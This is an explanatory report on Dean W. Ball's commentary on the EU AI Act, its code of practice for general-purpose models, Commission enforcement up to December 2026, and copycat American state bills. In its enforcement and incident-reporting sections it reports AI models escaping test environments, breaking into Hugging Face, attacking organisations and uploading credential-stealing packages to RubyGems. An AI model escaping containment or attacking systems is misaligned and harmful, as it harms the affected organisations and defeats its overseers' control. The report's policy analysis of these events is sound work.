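# Dean W. Ball and Hyperdimensional on the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI

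## What do the AI Act and its code of practice require, and who is Dean Ball?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages through August 2028. A voluntary code of practice, finalized in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can meet their duties under the law. Dean W. Ball, an American policy analyst, has commented on both since 2024, mostly in Hyperdimensional, a classical-liberal newsletter on AI policy.

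The Act contains two sets of rules, and Ball's arguments address them separately. One regulates AI systems according to their use, with heavy obligations for a program that ranks job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. The other applies to general-purpose models regardless of how people later use them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not include a chapter on these models in its 2021 proposal; lawmakers added one during the negotiations. Ball's February 2025 essay is about American bills that resemble the use-based rules, while his comments on the code of practice concern the chapter on general-purpose models.

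### The rules by use

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides AI systems into four levels of risk. Nine practices are banned, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Most AI systems are low-risk and carry few or no obligations.

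High-risk systems, the category just below banned ones, are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants, or safety components in transport networks. Their developers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Some organisations that use these systems will have duties too. A public body, for example, will have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before it puts a high-risk system into service, and send the results to the national authority. The Commission was still collecting comments on the template for that assessment in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

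None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law (Regulation 2026/1744) that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. Stand-alone systems such as CV sorters now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products until 2 August 2028, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The European Parliament had backed the delay by 569 votes to 45 to leave time for guidance and technical standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The Omnibus did not defer the duties for general-purpose models, as lawyers at the firm Steptoe point out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. So when Ball wrote in early 2025 about laws of the high-risk type, no company had yet had to carry out the duties in the European original.

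### The rules for general-purpose models

This chapter applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. The developer must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

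Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The definition is wide: it takes in effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". The developers of such models carry four further duties under *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
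- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against attackers.

Whether a model belongs in this group depends first on the computing power used to train it, measured in total arithmetic operations. This total is a rough proxy for capability. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold as 10^25 operations. The law presumes that models above the threshold pose systemic risk, though a developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools.

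A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

### What a signature on the code brings

Article 55 does not specify which evaluations are good enough or how much security is adequate. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to provide that detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every developer of a general-purpose model and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and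 is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Its central requirement is a safety framework, a written account of how the company tests for and limits severe risks.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), developers "may rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. Signing therefore gives them a recognised way to show that they comply, but the authorities may still disagree. Secondary sources often say, wrongly, that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities must treat a company as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The two articles attach that benefit to harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Commission requests from standards bodies. A developer who follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the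 Commission to assess.

Signing the code still has practical advantages. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act gives some support to the claim about fines, since it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting the amount. The AI Office will decide how much lighter the scrutiny is.

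Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list either. The Act's duties apply to all of these companies for any general-purpose model they offer in the EU, whether or not they signed.

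### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. That power covers new models; for models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. At the extreme, it can restrict a model's availability or require its withdrawal or recall. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Staffing may be one reason for this restraint, since the unit that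 evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

In July 2026, before the new powers had begun, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Anthropic then said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

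Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and raised the possibility of recalling models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Brussels had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. It followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder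 to monitor.

This was still the position on 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

It is debatable whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out in October. The legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market, and both breaches happened during testing. But Article 55 expressly requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The companies can rely on the definition and the Commission on Article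 55, and no court has ruled on the question.

Critics in Europe mostly want the Commission to move faster. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes complaints about the pace and resources of enforcement. He also reports an open letter from November that urged EU leaders to use their full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the complaint about self-declaration is hard to dismiss because Brussels learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code in full, and their cases already show that the Commission still questions companies that sign.

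### Dean W. Ball

Ball came to AI from state and local policy. According to the Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball*, he earned a history degree in 2014 and worked at two American think tanks, the Manhattan Institute and the Hoover Institution, before he became a research fellow at Mercatus, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. In 2025 he spent five months at the White House as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI programme. He then joined the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Since 6 July 2026 he has worked for OpenAI, where he leads Strategic Futures, a new team that advises the company's leaders on policy for the most advanced AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from shortly before he started, Ball said he would keep an independent public voice.

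The Act regulates Ball's employer, which the Commission is now questioning. That is relevant to anything he has written about European law since the summer of 2026, but it has little bearing on the three texts that matter most here, which he published at least ten months before he took the job.

Ball explained his general outlook most clearly in a long 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told Wiblin, meaning that an early rule relies on a guess about how the technology will turn out and is hard to undo if the guess is wrong. His main example was open-source AI. Ball thinks that freely available models might keep a few AI companies from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and he fears that rules against today's risks could cripple those models and so cause the concentration of power that people fear. He added that he might be wrong and open-source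 AI might turn out to be terrible. Because of that uncertainty, he favors taking small steps now and leaving the ambitious ones for later.

In another, more technical example, Ball considered future models that may learn on the job, either because they can hold far more text in working memory or because they can change their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. He argued that governing models with larger memories would be much the same as today, but that models that rewrite their own weights would pose quite different risks. He did not want lawmakers to commit to an approach before they knew which kind they were dealing with. He was similarly wary of compute thresholds, which he expected to "age really poorly". He was talking about a Californian bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the AI Act also uses a compute threshold, set at 10^25.

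These views don't come from doubt about the technology. In the same interview, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, though he thought it unlikely that a model would turn on humanity of its own accord. He also accepts early action where the problem is well defined. He thinks governments were right to prepare new encryption before quantum computers could break the old kind, because the mathematics of the threat was clear in advance.

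Wiblin replied that a government that waits for clarity may miss its chance, and that rules passed a little early can be tried out and improved year by year. Ball answered that democratic government is reactive by nature, and that a policy for millions of people needs much more confidence than a private bet. Much of the disagreement depends on how easily a legislature can correct a rule it made too soon. The Digital Omnibus gives some support to both views, because the EU revised its high-risk rules before they applied, but needed a new regulation to do so and finished with less than a week to spare.

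Three texts contain the core of what Ball has written on the European rules:

- **November 2024:** a comment on the draft code of practice, written with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, eight months before the final version.
- **February 2025:** "The EU AI Act Is Coming to America", a Hyperdimensional essay on American state bills that resemble the Act.
- **August 2025:** a Hyperdimensional essay that compares the final code with the bills on frontier AI then pending in California and New York.

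## What did Ball praise and criticise in the code of practice?

The first draft of the code came out in mid-November 2024, and the public had two weeks to comment. Brundage and Ball went through it section by section in a joint comment, *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. Their reaction was mostly friendly. They thought the draft raised many of the most important questions in AI safety, but complained that it often left them unanswered.

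General-purpose models were a late addition to the EU AI Act. In 2021, "AI" mostly meant programs with one job, such as spotting defective parts in a factory or predicting who would repay a loan. When ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added only a placeholder for general-purpose models, so a code of practice had to supply the details later.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025, made the same point in a talk in September 2026. He called the retrofitted law "a dog's dinner" and said he had warned members of the European Parliament at the time, according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026). Clegg does not oppose regulation as such. In the same talk, he called for baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every AI company.

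### Transparency

Brundage and Ball strongly supported transparency rules with a clear purpose. Companies already published much of what the draft required, such as a model's size, architecture and licence, when they released a new model. The draft also required developers to describe how they had acquired and processed their training data, what fraction came from each source, and its main characteristics. But a developer could comply with a few paragraphs or with hundreds of pages, and a description that long would burden small firms and might expose trade secrets. Brundage and Ball advised the drafters to work out who would benefit from the information before deciding how much to require.

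Elsewhere, Brundage and Ball wanted more disclosure than the draft, which only told companies to consider publishing the listed information. They proposed that a developer should normally publish whatever it gives to businesses that build on its model, since consumers often use the same model directly. They also wanted companies to disclose their security standards, and the AI Office to publish how often it allowed redactions and why.

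One item on the draft's list, the "objectives being optimised", could mean two things. If it meant the technical details of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, companies had a commercial reason to keep them private. If it meant the goals and values a company gives its AI, Ball thought the public should know them.

### Which risks should count

The draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Developers could add others, such as major accidents or harm to "human agency, or society as a whole".

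Brundage and Ball answered that "less is more". They argued that a long list would spread the attention of companies and regulators too thin, and that the draft gave no method for measuring the vaguer items. The main Western developers already tested whether their models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but it was much less clear how anyone would measure a model's effect on society as a whole. They therefore kept the first five risks, which they thought a developer could measure before release, and left out discrimination. Any risk added later would have to be measurable in advance and extreme, for example equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage.

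They also wanted developers to judge marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to that of models already available. Their example was automated AI research. Models in 2024 already wrote code and produced training data for other models, which fits a broad definition of automated research, but they were far from doing the whole job. Under a marginal test, developers would set aside what existing models can do and assess each further advance.

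The rule about measuring in advance has a drawback that the comment does not discuss. Some harms, such as effects on users' mental health, may become visible only after millions of people have used a model. The rule would keep those harms off the list, however large they became.

### The first-mover problem

The draft allowed lighter measures for a new model if others with the same capabilities were already in use "without significant systemic risks materialising". Brundage and Ball thought this would treat two developers of similar models very differently.

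Suppose developer A builds the first model with a new ability in biology. Several of the listed risks show up only after release, so A cannot prove in advance that the model is harmless and has to treat it as risky. A spends months on tests and adds a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The model is on the market for a year without causing harm. Developer B then finishes a model with the same ability, cites that record and skips much of the work.

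A has paid for evidence that its competitor, B, uses for free. The safety problem is worse, because A's clean record is evidence about a model with a filter, and B's model may not have one. Brundage and Ball asked what would follow if the first developer's precautions were the reason no harm occurred. They proposed defining systemic risk by characteristics that developers can observe before release, so that A and B would face the same test.

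### Paperwork, whistleblowers and revision

The draft required a safety framework setting out the company's general rules, and separate safety reports comparing those rules with what happened during development and use. Brundage and Ball wanted all frontier developers to publish their frameworks. They wanted to drop the reports, whose timing was unclear, and have companies update the framework with what they learned instead.

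The draft promised whistleblowers "appropriate" protection without explaining what that meant. The comment proposed protecting full-time employees from retaliation if they told a government authority, in good faith and on direct evidence, that their employer was breaking the AI Act. The protection would not cover people who made company secrets public. The comment also proposed that the AI Office set up a secure process for receiving reports.

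Brundage and Ball doubted that the drafters could settle questions such as what makes a good model evaluation by their April 2025 deadline. They suggested revising the code regularly, perhaps every year.

### How the final text compares

The final code appeared in July 2025, about three months late. The table compares the requests with the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and with the EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The European Commission is the source for how often the AI Office will review the code.

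| Request of November 2024 | Position in July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say how much detail the documentation needs | Standard form with recommended lengths for some answers | Partly met |
| Publish by default what business customers receive | Companies need only consider publication | Not met |
| Disclose security standards | Public summaries describe security measures in general terms | Partly met |
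| Publish figures on redactions | The AI Office sees unredacted documents, but has no duty to publish figures | Not met |
| Keep a short list of risks that are measurable before release | Four specified risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Met |
| Add other risks only if they are measurable and extreme | Developers must look for other risks; no damage threshold | Not met |
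| Judge marginal risk against available models | Lighter duties for models no riskier than a reference model | Partly met |
| Solve the first-mover problem | Strict conditions for relying on an earlier model, looser for models released before the code | Partly met |
| Publish safety frameworks | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Partly met |
| Drop the separate safety reports | A model report for the AI Office remains | Not met |
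| Specify whistleblower protection | Non-retaliation appears as an example of a healthy risk culture | Partly met |
| Revise about once a year | Review at least every two years | Partly met |

The comment may not have influenced the final text, even where the text matches a request. The drafters worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, any of which could have led to the same change.

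The specified list is even shorter than the one Brundage and Ball proposed. Automated AI research no longer has its own entry, but the definition of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models on their own. Discrimination is also gone from the list, but it is still covered in the second part of the exercise, in which developers have to search for further risks within the Act's wide definition. The examples include public mental health, the environment, "non-human welfare" and the concentration of power.

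The drafters could hardly have removed "society as a whole", because it is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They did narrow the search by counting a risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to say clearly that it would enforce the duties only for such risks. They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The amount of work the open-ended search creates therefore depends heavily on the AI Office.

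The rule for similar models improved most from the draft. Developer B can now rely on an earlier model only if that model has been through a full risk assessment with acceptable results, or was on the market before the code came out. B must also know the earlier model well, including its architecture and safeguards. B's own model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. B must also know of no difference in safeguards that could make its model materially more dangerous. Competitors rarely know that much about a closed model, so B will usually have to do the full assessment itself.

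In practice the rule mainly helps companies with several models of their own. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of Anthropic training its models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra work to do on them. For instance, they need no outside evaluators or public summary. A little of the old problem remains because of the exception for models released before July 2025. Such a model can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, provided the developer has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

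The final code requires separate model reports, which Brundage and Ball had argued against. A company must give the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, although the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. In the report, the company justifies its decision to release the model, describes the safeguards and gives the results of evaluations, including at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It generally has to update the reports for its most capable models every six months. That is a lot of paperwork, but the AI Office could learn little from a framework alone about whether a particular model met the company's promises. The final text also sets the dates that the draft had left unclear.

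The results on transparency are mixed. The European Commission's documentation form recommends 20 words on a model's architecture and 100 on its main design choices, so developers know that a short answer will do on those points. But most of the information goes to the AI Office on request or to businesses that build on the model, not to the public. Brundage and Ball wanted to make a model's goals and values public. The model report must state which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse, but the public summary need not include any of this.

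The whistleblower clause is broader than their proposal because it covers anyone who passes on work-related information about systemic risks, not only full-time employees. But it is weaker in that it lists non-retaliation as only one of several examples of good practice. The code also did not create the reporting channel they wanted. Its chairs were still urging the AI Office to set one up when the code came out.

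### Ball's verdict on the final code

In August 2025 Ball mentioned the code again, in one sentence of *What's up with the States?*, a Hyperdimensional essay on American state bills. He called it "a much more intensive 'voluntary' regulation" than the frontier transparency bills then pending in California and New York. His tone was harsher than in November 2024, although this time he was writing alone and about a finished text.

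"Intensive" is a fair description. Besides the model reports, signatories commit to outside evaluations, continuous monitoring after release, and security against criminals and their own staff. They also agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. The quotation marks around "voluntary" are also partly fair, since the Act binds companies that don't sign.

Ball liked the American bills partly because they let developers write their own safety rules. The European code leaves more to companies than his remark suggests, since each signatory defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. Some critics thought this far too generous. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes the Future Society, an AI governance organisation, which complained that companies had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk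 management". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still called the burden disproportionate, while Mistral found the rules "manageable". The burden comes mainly from what companies must document and submit to the AI Office, as the code sets much lighter limits on their models.

### The case that the code improves safety

Supporters think the documentation will itself change how companies behave. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback during the drafting, argued in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's safety framework at the time fully covered all four specified risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also tended to measure only what a model could do. The code requires them to estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm and describe how it might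 happen. They must also set their risk levels in advance, which makes it harder to move a limit when a profitable model is about to cross it.

Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, gave an example of a moving limit. He said Anthropic had removed insider threats from the definition of one of its security levels ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspected that protection against insiders had proved too hard to finish in time. The code requires signatories to plan for insider threats, so a company that signs cannot simply drop them from its plans.

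Campos also argued against the closed list of risks that Brundage and Ball wanted. Early language models could not learn a new task from examples in a prompt, but later ones unexpectedly could, which created new ways to misuse them. Developers who test only for listed risks may overlook such a change. This is a good argument for open-ended testing of what a model can do, but a weaker one for making companies consider everything from economic security to animal welfare, because of the measurement problems Brundage and Ball described.

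Both defences appeared in the summer of 2025, within six weeks of the code's publication. They are not independent, because Campos commented on a draft of Papadatos's article. They show that the code demanded more than companies were doing at the time, but not whether companies then became safer. Campos guessed that signatories would be meeting roughly three quarters of the commitments by mid-2026.

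### What the incident rules miss

By mid-2026 attention had moved to the code's rules on reporting serious incidents, which Brundage and Ball had not discussed. Signatories must report these incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argued that the European rules still cover too little.

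The Act's definition of a serious incident is part of the problem. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, which involved about 700 AI agents.

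Cybersecurity breaches count only because the code and the Commission's guidelines mention them, and neither document binds the courts. This supports what Brundage and Ball wrote about a law designed for narrow systems. It also shows a benefit of the detail that Ball later criticised, because the code covers a case that the Act's wording probably misses.

Another limit is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack was internal and not intended for release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it while the incident was under way. LawAI considers Sol the more natural basis for a duty to report. If only internal models had been involved, a company could have argued that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

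OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to LawAI, although Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a blog post. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

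LawAI wants the AI Office to state that attacks by a model count as serious incidents, and to include near misses that reveal a materially higher risk. Companies currently have to consider near misses in their own reviews, but need not report one by itself. A broader duty would mean more work for the AI Office's small evaluation unit. LawAI also suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do, which would give developers a reason to report even when the law is unclear.

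## Did the AI Act spread to the United States, and at what cost?

In February 2025 US Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the Trump administration would not follow Europe's lead on AI regulation. The same week, Ball (2025) pointed out in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* that state legislatures were already following Europe's lead. He listed 12 states considering algorithmic discrimination bills similar to SB 205, which Colorado had passed in May 2024. These bills resemble the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and Ball thought they would cost American business far more than they were worth.

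### How the bills work

The bills apply when AI is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", one that affects a person's access to things like jobs, education, loans or insurance, or their terms and price. A business that uses AI this way must write and follow a risk management plan and complete an impact assessment for every covered use. The AI's developer must monitor its product, write its own risk plan and give customers the information they need for their paperwork.

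If the system discriminates, both companies may be liable for negligence, on top of any state penalties. Colorado's law, for example, required developers to use "reasonable care" against "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", as Axios (2025) reported.

Ball's main example is a business owner who filters résumés with ChatGPT. The owner still decides whom to hire, but sees only the candidates that ChatGPT let through. If that makes ChatGPT a substantial factor in the hiring decision, the owner needs a risk plan and an impact assessment, and OpenAI may have a developer's duties because its product can be used for hiring. Ball then considered a job advertisement on social media, where the platform's algorithm might show it mostly to young people or to men. He wrote that "we have very little idea" whether the owner would need an impact assessment to buy the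 ad.

But a narrower definition can be easy to evade. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software applies only where the software in effect makes the decision, so employers can avoid it by having someone glance at the results. Advocates therefore wanted broader wording in the state bills. In January 2025 the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2025) urged lawmakers to adopt broad definitions "without loopholes" and to let individuals sue. After months of meetings, the task force Colorado had set up to improve its law still reported "firm disagreement" over what a substantial factor was.

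General-purpose AI makes the paperwork harder to limit. A company that buys a program for ranking applicants can write one assessment for it. If its staff use a chatbot to rank applicants, set prices and decide on refunds, the company has to work out which of those uses the law covers and write an assessment for each.

### Where the text came from

The best evidence for Ball's claim is the wording of the bills. The AI Act exempts a system from high-risk status if it is meant to "perform a narrow procedural task" or "improve the result of a previously completed human activity". Virginia's HB 2094 contained both phrases word for word. Its other two exemptions, for detecting patterns in past decisions and for preparatory tasks, were very close to the European text.

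The Act exempts a system that detects patterns only if it is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment "without proper human review". The Virginia text that Ball quotes has no such condition, so the bill was looser than the Act on this point. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called the bill "full of loopholes", the opposite of Ball's complaint.

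The impact assessments are less alike. Both cover the system's purpose, its risks and how people will oversee it, but Virginia's focuses on discrimination while the European one deals with fundamental rights in general. The Act also limits the requirement to some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services. An ordinary private employer who uses AI to filter résumés would therefore have had to write an assessment under the state bills, but not in Europe.

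Ball traced the bills to a working group of state lawmakers convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank funded largely by business. In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) said the group had over 200 members from more than 45 states. Its steering committee included Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's law, and Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the Texas bill. Ball noted that nearly every state legislator on the committee had introduced such a bill. He conceded that it was "impossible to say who 'led'" the effort, but did not believe the Forum had been entirely neutral.

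Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum, replied on 25 February 2025 that the organisation "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states". The Forum said that lawmakers set the agenda and its staff only facilitated. It also said it had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Forum withdrew from the working group to protect its reputation for neutrality.

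The lawmakers coordinated. In an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they said they were "working together on legislation for 2025" and planned to release draft models. The Future of Privacy Forum, which hosted the group, also "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", according to one of its reports. But none of this shows that the Forum wrote the bills. Legislators could have copied the European phrases from the Act or from each other. The group met under a confidentiality rule, according to the Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, so outsiders have little chance of finding out.

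### Two kinds of Brussels effect

Ball wrote that the "Brussels Effect seems to be winning". Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term, distinguishes two versions. In the de facto version, companies apply EU rules worldwide because offering separate products in separate markets is too difficult or expensive. In the de jure version, other governments pass similar laws. Ball described the effect as European rules becoming the "de facto worldwide standard", but all his evidence is of copied laws, which fits the de jure version.

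Bradford expects the first kind to help bring about the second, because companies that already follow an EU rule have a reason to want their competitors at home to follow it too. That could not have happened with the high-risk rules, because they had not yet taken effect. For the same reason, the states had no European experience to learn from.

A good example of the de facto kind came in August 2026, when Anthropic began to watermark text written by its Claude models. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company is adding the watermark to comply with the Act, and that it signed a separate EU code on AI-generated content in July. Anthropic is applying the watermark globally because, it says, "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region".

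Watermarking relies on choices between words that would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". A secret key and the preceding words determine the choice, instead of the usual random number. This leaves a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that the watermark covers supported models wherever Claude is offered, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Americans who have never dealt with the EU therefore get text marked under a European rule.

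The EU law may not be the only reason for Anthropic's worldwide text watermark. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day, although Anthropic cites only the EU law. The worldwide watermark may not last, since Anthropic also says it will keep looking at other approaches. Not all other companies have gone as far with text. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's efforts were mostly about images and audio.

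### What compliance would cost

For the cost of the state bills, Ball used an estimate of the AI Act's costs from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. He misread both of its figures when he wrote that the Act could add up to 17% to a company's AI spending and would usually add 5 to 15%.

The 17% comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. They estimated that for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, the staff time and purchases needed to meet five requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. Robustness and accuracy were the most expensive at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. Record-keeping, information for users and training data made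 up the rest.

That total is for a company that does none of this work already, but most developers test their products and keep some records. When Renda and colleagues allowed for existing practice and for companies learning over time, the cost fell to €18,629, or 11%. It applies only to high-risk systems, which they assumed to be a tenth of all systems.

CEPS had corrected the same mistake before. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the law's cost at more than €30 billion, apparently by applying the 17% to all AI investment. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) called the result "grossly exaggerated". The same note reports that the Commission expected 5 to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, which is probably where the range mistaken for a cost came from.

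The European Commission's own cost estimates were lower. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, plus another 2–5% for verification. Part of the gap exists because the Commission left out some categories of cost, as *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out.

On Ball's reading, a company that spends $1 million on AI would pay between $50,000 and $170,000 to comply, whatever it used the AI for. The table shows what the original estimates imply.

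| Estimate | All spending high-risk | A tenth high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, no existing controls (17.2%) | $172,000 | $17,200 |
| Renda and colleagues, existing practice counted (11%) | $110,000 | $11,000 |
| European Commission, including verification (up to 10%) | $100,000 | $10,000 |

So for a company with a typical mix of uses, the cost is at most about 1.7% of AI spending, a tenth of Ball's upper figure.

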